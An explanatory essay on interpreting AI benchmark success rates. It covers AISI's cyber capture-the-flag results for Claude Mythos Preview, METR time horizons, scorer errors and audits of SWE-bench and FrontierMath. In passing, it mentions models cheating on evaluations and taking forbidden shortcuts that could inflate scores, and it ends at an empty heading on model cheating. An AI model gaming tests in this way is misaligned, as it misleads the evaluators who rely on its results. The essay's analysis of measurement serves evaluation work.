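# What an AI model's success rate on expert-level tasks does and does not tell you

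## What a reported success rate measures

A success rate is the share of an AI model's attempts at a set of tasks that succeed. AI developers and government institutes publish success rates for work that normally takes a trained specialist, such as breaking into computer systems, troubleshooting laboratory experiments, solving research-level mathematics or repairing software. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published one for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April. AISI had tested the model on hacking exercises at four levels of difficulty. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on the "expert-level" exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

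### From one attempt to a percentage

The exercises are capture-the-flag tasks, a format also used in competitions between human hackers. The model is given a simulated computer system with a weakness, which it is meant to exploit to find the flag, a string of letters and numbers hidden in the system. A task might require reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled code) or attacking a website or weak encryption. AISI maintains a collection of these tasks and tests successive models on it. Such a collection, with a fixed scoring method that lets evaluators compare models, is called a benchmark. AISI keeps the tasks private to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot examine an expert-level task to judge how hard it is.

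An attempt, or run, is one try by the model at one task. It starts when the model receives its instructions and ends when the model succeeds, stops or exhausts its budget. Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. For the expert-level tasks, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed results from AISI's capture-the-flag suite under the same cap. They counted all tokens towards it, including those the model read, wrote and used for reasoning. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, when it ran slightly older models with the same limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

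A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that carries out the model's commands, returns the results and manages its memory. Fifty million tokens are far more than a model can process at once (the limit is 200,000 for some of the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested), so in AISI's long runs the scaffold replaces older parts of the record with a summary. The 73% measures the model and scaffold together, and another team might have got a different percentage from the same model with other software.

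Scoring in capture-the-flag tasks is all or nothing, so a model that does nine tenths of the work and then runs out of tokens gets the same zero as one that never found a way in. In the AISI data that McFadyen and colleagues used, the software reported to the model whether it had completed the task but not whether it had made partial progress, and a wrong answer did not end the attempt. AISI's April page omits such details. AISI has since stated, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that its staff read through the records of attempts for every capability evaluation it publishes to make sure that forbidden shortcuts have not inflated the results.

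What remains is the averaging. AISI set out its method in the appendix to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. For each task it works out the share of attempts that succeeded, so that three successes in ten attempts count as 0.3. It then takes the mean of these shares over all the tasks. With N tasks, and with s₁ successes in k₁ attempts at task 1, s₂ successes in k₂ attempts at task 2 and so on:

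success rate = (1/N) × (s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + … + s_N/k_N)

Each task counts equally, however long or hard it is. If every task gets the same number of attempts, the formula reduces to total successes divided by total attempts, so one can read AISI's figure as success on 73% of attempts.

When a model attempts each task several times, a 73% success rate is the average share of attempts that succeeded, not the share of tasks the model can solve. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, with five attempts at each. A model that succeeds every time on two of the tasks and once on the third scores (1 + 1 + 0.2)/3, or 73%. A model that succeeds four times on two of the tasks and three times on the third also scores 73%. Both models have solved all three tasks at least once, but the second has solved none of them on every attempt.

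### What AISI reported and what it left out

AISI gave its test settings in the captions to two charts. One chart covers the lower tiers, "technical non-expert" and "apprentice", and includes models going back to November 2022. The token budget for these tests was 2.5 million, and models up to Claude 4 Opus had ten attempts per task, while models from GPT-5 onwards had five. The other chart covers the "practitioner" and "expert" tiers and includes models since August 2025, with five attempts per task and a budget of 50 million tokens.

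The change in token budget between the charts is easy to overlook. AISI's text gives only the expert figure, but the news site The Decoder, in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, gave approximate success rates for the other tiers: 95% for technical non-expert, 85% for apprentice and 93% for practitioner. Mythos Preview thus appears to have done better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice tasks, which are meant for people with much less experience. The twentyfold difference in tokens probably explains at least part of this, and it means that the four tiers' percentages are not directly comparable. AISI later warned, in *More compute, more capability*, that a single score doesn't show how much computing the evaluators allowed.

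The remark about April 2025 needs similar care, because the chart for the upper tiers begins with models from August 2025 and so contains none of the earlier failures. AISI also did not state on the page what budget the earlier models had when they failed. Its Trends Report supports the general claim that in 2025 AISI tested the first model able to complete any expert-level task. A rise from nothing to 73% in about a year is a large change, but the April page does not show how much of it came from better models and how much from longer attempts.

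AISI's page reports the 73% without four facts a reader would want: the number of expert-level tasks, the definition of that tier, a margin of error, and a human score on the same tasks. Other AISI publications provide some of them.

According to the glossary of the Trends Report, AISI grades its tasks by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them, and its experts are veterans with at least ten years in the field and deep knowledge of both attack and defence. The closest available source for the number of tasks is a footnote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026. For that study, AISI used 70 of the suite's 96 tasks and broke the 70 down by tier. The table lists these counts beside the April results.

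| Tier | Experience a person would need | Tasks in the July 2026 subset | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Token budget per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little or no security knowledge | 18 | about 95% | 2.5 million |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 | about 85% | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 | about 93% | 50 million |
| Expert | At least 10 years | 8 | 73% | 50 million |

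Only eight of the 70 tasks are expert-level. It is unclear whether AISI used the same eight in April, since the suite has more than one version. McFadyen and colleagues worked with 71 tasks, and the 26 tasks outside the July subset may include more from the expert tier. Eight tasks with five attempts each would make 40 attempts, and 29 successes would give 72.5%, which fits the published figure. But 33 successes in 45 attempts on nine tasks would fit it too, so the number of tasks can't be determined from the percentage. If there were eight, each task accounted for 12.5 percentage points of the result.

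AISI has published a method for calculating the margin of error, but these documents don't give a value. The Trends Report calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the per-task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. The standard error measures how much a result might change if the tasks had been different ones of the same kind. Calculating it for the 73% would require the results for each expert-level task, which the April page does not include. When AISI first reported on runs of 50 million tokens, it cautioned that it had too few samples to estimate true success rates precisely.

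A human score is harder still to find. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI says it timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in the suite and used experts' estimates for the rest. This gives a working time for each task, such as 16 minutes or eight hours, but not the share of experts who would find the flag if each had five attempts. None of the AISI publications named here includes that share. Experts would not necessarily score near 100%: people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. A security veteran might score above 73% on the expert-level tasks, or well below it.

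The name "Mythos Preview" also refers to more than one version of the model. After the April tests, AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model), and in May it reported that this checkpoint produced stronger results. By then, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that AISI expects to take a human expert eight hours or more, using only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI grouped these results by task length rather than by tier, so they do not update the 73% figure directly. They suggest, however, that within weeks the figure was out of date as a description of what "Mythos Preview" could do.

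### How the press restated the figure

When the press reported the result, Anthropic was letting only about 50 companies use the model, reportedly because of worries about cybersecurity. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, ran the headline *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks No AI Could Solve Before*. The headline turned a share of attempts into a share of tasks. It also left out the date, which makes Mythos Preview seem to be the first model to solve any expert-level task, though other models had been solving some of them since 2025. The body of the article got both points right, giving 73% as a success rate and including the date of April 2025.

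Another site, Blockport, used the headline *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* (capture-the-flag tasks). The headline also omits that the 73% was for the expert tier, which is what made it remarkable. This makes the model's result on capture-the-flag tasks in general look worse than it was, since the model scored higher in every other tier. *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, from the business technology site UC Today, made the same change from attempts to tasks for the apprentice tier, describing the result as "completing more than 85% of challenges".

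A success rate measured over attempts, if read as a share of tasks, can understate how many tasks the model is able to solve and overstate how many it solves reliably. The share of tasks that the model solves at least once is never lower than its success rate, and the share that it solves every time is never higher.

The Decoder kept more of the original than the headlines did. It reported the "73 percent success rate at expert level", both token budgets, and the warning AISI placed directly after its capture-the-flag results, that even expert-level tasks of this kind "only test specific skills in isolation". Attacking a real organisation means chaining dozens of steps across many machines, which takes human experts hours, days or weeks. AISI therefore also tested the model on simulated company networks and reported those results separately.

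To draw a conclusion from the 73%, a reader needs to know why AISI decided that these tasks need an expert and whether capturing a flag shows that the model has the skill the task was meant to test. In fields without flags, the reader also needs to know who decides what counts as success. Other open questions are whether the model found most of the flags every time or all of them most of the time, and how much the percentage would change with a different small set of tasks, more tokens or a better scaffold. The reader also needs to know what human experts would score on the same tasks under the same conditions. Judging the risk of an attack requires knowing whether the model would still succeed against an actively defended system and, if so, how much more damage an attacker could do with it than with existing tools and skills.

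## How tasks come to be called expert-level

No common standard exists for calling a task expert-level, so each benchmark's makers choose their own. Some use the qualifications of the people who wrote or checked the questions. AISI uses the years of experience a person would need, and other evaluators use the time a skilled person takes to finish. A task can meet one of these standards and not another. A specialist might answer an obscure question about her own field in a minute, while a tedious data-cleaning job could take a beginner a whole day.

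### Questions that experts wrote and models failed

The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam is called expert-level because specialists around the world wrote its questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, organised the benchmark and collected the questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, each either multiple-choice or with a short answer that software can check. Reviewers with graduate-level training commented on the submissions, and the organisers and expert reviewers then decided which to accept.

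"Expert" describes the people who wrote and approved the questions. Most experts might still be unable to answer them, because nobody specializes in dozens of subjects, and even within one discipline experts often get each other's questions wrong, as they did on AISI's biology and chemistry sets.

The organisers tried each submitted question on several of the leading models at the time and rejected it if they answered correctly. About 13,000 questions passed this filter and went on to review. The organisers used the filter because leading models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU, an older and widely used set of academic questions, and a benchmark is no longer useful for telling models apart when they all score that high. But the filter also lowers the first scores, regardless of the models' ability.

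Suppose a model always answers half of the submitted questions correctly and has a 20% chance of getting each of the others right. It would score about 60% on the whole pool. If the organisers give it one attempt at each question and discard every question it gets right, this removes the easy half and about a fifth of the hard half. The same model would then score about 20% on the remaining questions, 40 points lower than on the whole pool.

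Phan and colleagues report low accuracy for every frontier model they tested and conclude that a significant gap separates the models from human experts on closed-ended academic questions. There may well have been such a gap, but the low scores are weak evidence of its size. A panel of professors would also have done badly if the organisers had kept only the questions the professors got wrong. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, make this criticism of benchmarks in general in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and give Humanity's Last Exam as an example.

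The models were also badly overconfident. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points on the measure Phan and colleagues used. The filter probably inflated this result too, because it removed questions that a model answered confidently and correctly but kept those it answered confidently and wrongly.

This filtering also affects comparisons with later models. If two equally capable models have different gaps in their knowledge and the organisers use only the first as a filter, the second will score higher on the finished benchmark, because the questions target the first model's gaps. Some of the early improvement on such a benchmark can therefore come from testing models that weren't used to choose the questions. The filter can also let through questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers correctly is marked as failing.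 The organisers relied on human review, and on a period of public review after the release, to catch such errors.

### Tiers of experience

AISI sorts tasks into four tiers by the kind of person who could do them, regardless of who wrote them. This makes results easy to explain to people outside the field. In its Trends Report, for example, AISI summarised two years of progress by saying that models went from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025.

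The boundaries between tiers are loose. One summary in the Trends Report describes apprentice-level tasks as needing less than a year of experience, while AISI elsewhere gives one to three years for the same tier. Years of experience are also a coarse measure of skill in a field as specialised as security. Someone who has spent 15 years attacking company networks may never have broken weak encryption, while a student who enters hacking competitions may do it every weekend. Calling a task expert-level in this sense is a judgement about a typical career, and two knowledgeable people could place the same task in different tiers.

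A tier also doesn't show how much work a task involves. A short exercise may require an insight that only a veteran would have. The Trends Report sorts software tasks by how long AISI's experts think a person would need, rather than by experience. On tasks longer than an hour, the success rate of the best models rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to 42% by mid-2025.

### How the mix of tasks changes the percentage

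Whatever the basis of the label, tasks that share it still differ in difficulty, and the success rate depends on how many of each kind the benchmark contains. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners use to compare people who took different tests, offers a simple way to see how much this matters. In its most basic form, the probability p of success on a task is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

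A model's ability and a task's difficulty are measured on the same scale, and when they are equal the model has a 50% chance of success. If a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty of every task in set A, the formula gives a success rate of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, which happens to be the figure AISI published for Mythos Preview. If the tasks in set B are two units harder, the same model is one unit below them and scores 27%. On a benchmark that draws equally on both sets, it scores 50%.

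A stronger model can score lower than a weaker one if its test is harder, so comparing percentages without looking at the tasks can rank the models in the wrong order. A model one unit more able than the first would score 50% on set B, compared with the first model's 73% on set A.

Reporting each tier separately reduces the problem but does not remove it, especially when a tier is small. If a tier contains eight tasks like those in set A, replacing two of them with tasks from set B lowers the expected score from 73% to 62%.

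A model can be good at one kind of work and poor at another, but the formula assumes that a single number captures how hard a task is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, reports that the agents working alone succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. On a benchmark split evenly between monitoring and writing serving code, these agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring made up nine tenths of the benchmark, they would succeed 74% of the time.

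### Measuring difficulty in working time

Some evaluators rate tasks by how long they take people to complete, from seconds to days, instead of labelling them expert-level or not. METR uses these times to define a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed at a given rate, such as 50%.

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest was to pick out which of four files is a shell script (three seconds). A longer one was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and one of the longest was to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster (eight hours). METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the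 times from successful attempts. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. For 21 tasks METR had no timed attempts and used researchers' estimates.

Each model then attempts the same tasks, about eight times per task in the original study. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task produces a graded score, METR sets a pass mark based on how well people did.

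The next step is to fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, and METR fits h and β separately to each model's results. This is the item-response formula again, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. The new term, β, controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Examiners normally estimate a question's difficulty from how many people get it wrong, whereas METR uses the human times. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from ten to twenty.

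Finally, METR reads the time horizons off the curve. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve reaches 80%. With natural logarithms, this is h / 4^(1/β). When β is small, the curve is flat and the two horizons are far apart.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, explains that the hours in the result measure how difficult a task is for a person. They are easy to misread as how long a model can work on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

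### One model, two time horizons

The choice between 50% and 80% makes a large difference. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version of its suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which quotes METR's data file, gives these values on that version for two Anthropic models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
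|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Opus 4.6 can be described as handling 12-hour tasks, at a 50% success rate, or tasks of a little over an hour, at 80%, and both figures come from the same curve. The tenfold gap in task length implies a β of about 0.6. With that value, the curve predicts success on about two thirds of four-hour tasks and still on 40% of tasks that take a person 24 hours. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it should look at the 80% figure or ask for a higher one. The 50% figure might reasonably matter more to someone worried about an attacker who can fail many times and keep trying.

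Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% time horizon grew by a factor of almost two and a half, but the 80% time horizon grew by only about 40%. The two models' confidence intervals overlap for both measures, so neither increase is precise.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low bar that doesn't show whether a model is reliable. METR agrees that higher rates would be useful but argues that it cannot measure them well. Measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result badly. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 207 days and the 80% time horizon every 204 days. The choice of rate therefore made little difference to the long-run trend, but it matters a great deal for judging what a particular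 model can do today.

### Whose time, and who measured it

A time horizon depends on who was timed doing the tasks. METR's testers had about five years of relevant experience on average, but they were new to the project each task came from. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. At that ratio, a job that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer between about 27 and 96 minutes. The models performed as would be expected from the contractors' times, and worse than would be expected from the maintainers' times.

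Only successful attempts count towards the human times. On the longer tasks in the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. If those who failed would have needed more time, the averages make hard tasks look shorter than they are, although some people may have failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the sample of testers was so small and biased that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the results. That seems too strong. Such a sample could make every human time wrong by a large factor, but the same error would then apply to all models, so the ratio between an old model's time horizon and a new one's would still hold. Kwa and colleagues give a similar reason for trusting the trend more than any single model's time horizon.

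Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. AISI, which applies METR's method to its capture-the-flag tasks, has only a few human timings for its six tasks of that length. Paying several security specialists for a full day each to time a single exercise is expensive, and some of them will fail to complete it.

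### When models outgrow the suite

Evaluators can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if they have tasks it often fails, and few such tasks remain for the best models. AISI's longest capture-the-flag task takes an expert 12 hours. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, did the same on five of them. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt so that results stay comparable over time. It reports that without the limit, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

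METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on Time Horizon 1.1. The interval for Opus 4.6 already showed the problem, running from about five hours to 60. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that when a model solves even the hardest tasks, evaluators have no clear upper bound. With so few failures, details of the calculation start to matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which alone shortened recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. How evaluators treat attempts in which a model cheated can also change the estimate.

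Marcus argues that METR's suite has plenty of room left if the threshold is 80% success instead of 50%. Opus 4.6's 70-minute time horizon at 80% supports him for METR's software tasks. But AISI already uses the 80% threshold for its cyber tasks, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still reached the limit of that suite.

Adding tasks to a suite changes the mix, which can change a model's result. When METR re-tested some older models on the new suite in January, their time horizons changed even though the models were the same. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs. The new estimates made progress look faster, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

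### Human time and machine difficulty

Even when human completion times are measured perfectly, tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance" because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily complete some that people find hard.

Human time predicts success fairly well over a wide range of task lengths. In the original study, it accounted for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. But those tasks took people from seconds to many hours, and almost any measure of effort would separate naming a file type from a day of engineering. Among tasks of similar length, human time is much less informative. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third,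 always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

OpenAI's internal figures also suggest that the kind of work predicts an agent's success better than the number of hours it would take a person. In October 2026 its agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. That 11-point difference is much smaller than the 54-point difference between monitoring training runs and writing serving code.

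For the same reason, a time horizon measured in one field cannot be applied to another. METR acknowledged in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the narrow range of its tasks was an important limitation. It has since said it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour time horizon in software is weak evidence that the model could do 12 hours of a lawyer's or a biologist's work.

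METR tried to address both the shortage of long tasks and their narrowness in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

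The working week is not directly comparable to the 12 hours for Opus 4.6, because the tasks are different. It also matters which success rate the week refers to, since Opus 4.6's time horizon at 80% success is only a tenth as long as at 50%.

The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI capabilities. No hidden string or automatic check can settle whether a test design is useful, so METR asked its own researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

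## How success is judged

Most benchmarks avoid the expense of expert judges by using tasks that a computer can score. Whatever marks an attempt as a success or a failure, whether software, another AI model or a panel of experts, is called the scorer. A scorer can make two kinds of mistake. A false pass is a bad attempt that it accepts, and a false failure is a good attempt that it rejects. Suppose a model truly succeeds on a share s of its attempts, and the scorer wrongly rejects a share f of the good attempts and wrongly accepts a share g of the bad ones. The success rate will then come out as:

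measured rate = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × g

If grading accepts 10% of unsuccessful attempts and rejects 10% of successful ones, a model that truly succeeds 10% of the time will score 18%, because most of its attempts are unsuccessful and a tenth of those are accepted. A model that truly succeeds 90% of the time will score 82%. The real difference between the two models is 80 points, but the measured difference is 64.

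### Kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer compares the model's answer with a reference answer. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, works this way. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. This method can fail a correct answer when the reference answer is wrong, and it can pass a model that guessed. In a comment on the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone who had written problems for the benchmark said that some are much easier to guess than others. A model might calculate a few small cases, find a pattern and submit the right number without being able to prove it.

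The flag in a capture-the-flag task is also an exact answer, but it is a long random string that a model has practically no chance of guessing. A false pass is more likely to come from a shortcut, for example if the evaluators have left the flag in a file that the model can read without breaking into anything. A fault in the simulated system can also make the flag impossible to reach, so that every attempt fails.

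Automated tests usually score software tasks by running the model's code and checking what it does. They reject good code if they require too much and accept bad code if they check too little.

Mathematical proofs are harder to score. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, software can check every step. A false pass is then possible only if the problem's translation into Lean is wrong. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* says that AI translated 18 of the benchmark's 68 problems, and that errors may remain because Epoch's staff are not Lean experts.

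Proofs in ordinary language need expert readers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs. Grading a single proof normally takes half a year or more. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, but some proofs were so borderline that the final scores depended partly on chance. Experts often use a rubric, a written list of criteria, to make their decisions more consistent, but they still have to decide whether a flaw is minor.

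Grading with another language model is much cheaper, but the grader may accept a fluent wrong answer or reject a correct one because it is in an unexpected form. Changing the grader can change the scores and the ranking of the models. On mathematics problems, graders also disagree more often as the problems get harder, so they are least reliable on the tasks most likely to be labeled expert-level.

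### What audits of benchmarks found

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and writes a patch, a change to the project's code. The scorer runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. To count as a success, the patch must pass all of them. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keeping those that seemed sound.

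Many unsound problems got into SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to improve the handling of type hints in Python, and its tests rejected any solution without a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, the tests for one problem covered three bugs, though its description covered only one.

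OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited, but it audited only the 138 that o3 often failed. That choice, like the filter for Humanity's Last Exam, favours problems with faulty scoring. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. o3 reliably passed the 362 problems outside the audit, so their tests can't be impossible to pass. Some of those tests could be too lenient, but an audit of failures would miss them because lenient tests produce passes.

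If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6% without knowing what the hidden tests required. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In that audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. *SWE-bench Pro is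 even worse*, a LessWrong forum post about an independent audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. This excludes some broken tasks, such as those that are easy to pass because their tests are too lenient.

The engineers found lenient tests to be the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents found the same in 4.1%. Lenient tests may help explain how the best score on SWE-bench Pro reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, and it would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of those passes may be deserved, because a flawed task can still be solvable. Others probably came from lenient tests or from models that already knew the original solution.

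In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. After people checked the results, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the benchmark. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores then rose across the board and the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The errors had therefore mostly made models look worse at mathematics than they were, without favouring one model much over another.

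| Benchmark | Full set | Tasks that reviewers examined | Found flawed | Share of full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | at least 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 to 249 | 27% to 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | Full set | 147 | 42% |

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Even sound tests check only part of what makes code usable. For example, they don't show whether other people can read and maintain it. METR has run two studies comparing automated tests with human review of the same code.

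METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The model's work passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's patches, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes. One of the four got the main function wrong despite passing. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that these four patches would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the developers' average time per task.

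Four patches are very few, and the reviewers did not work on the projects. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a larger study by METR, improved on both points. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Four maintainers, people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the patches covered 95 of its 500 problems. Five models wrote the patches: three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7 and 4.5), Claude 4 Opus and GPT-5.

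The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of these. Since even good patches often failed the review, METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%. A model with an approval rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and that the maintainers would have merged their patches on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. According to METR, roughly half of the patches that passed would not be merged. Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, while others broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the problem.

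As a check on false failures, the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found acceptable patches for only one of the 27. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit because a patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad. OpenAI examined whether the tests could reject a correct solution, while METR examined whether particular rejected patches were good enough to merge. METR's sample is also too small to rule out a false-failure rate of 10% or more.

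The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the study did not measure the gap between pass rates and maintainer approval for current models. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening by about 10 percentage points a year, but the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The models had one chance to submit, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, only that readers will expect too much if they take a 60% pass rate as the share of problems a model can resolve to a maintainer's satisfaction.

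### Partial credit

A scorer can also give credit for unfinished work. OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, has a full-completion score, which counts only finished tasks, and a partial score, which also counts progress on unfinished ones. One model's full-completion score is not comparable to another's partial score.

Giving partial credit can change which model ranks higher on a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with five steps each. Model A completes four steps of every task, while model B fully completes five tasks and completes no steps of the other five. If only fully completed tasks count, model A scores 0% and model B scores 50%. If each completed step earns credit, model A scores 80% and model B still scores 50%.

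In METR's study, maintainers approved 68% of the human-written patches, but on average they rated the patches as about 90% of the way to being acceptable.

A full-completion score hides useful ability when a person could easily do the last step. Partial credit captures that ability, and it can also show progress between models that all score zero for full completion. But it exaggerates how close a model is to doing the job when the last step is the difficult one.

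### When a model cheats

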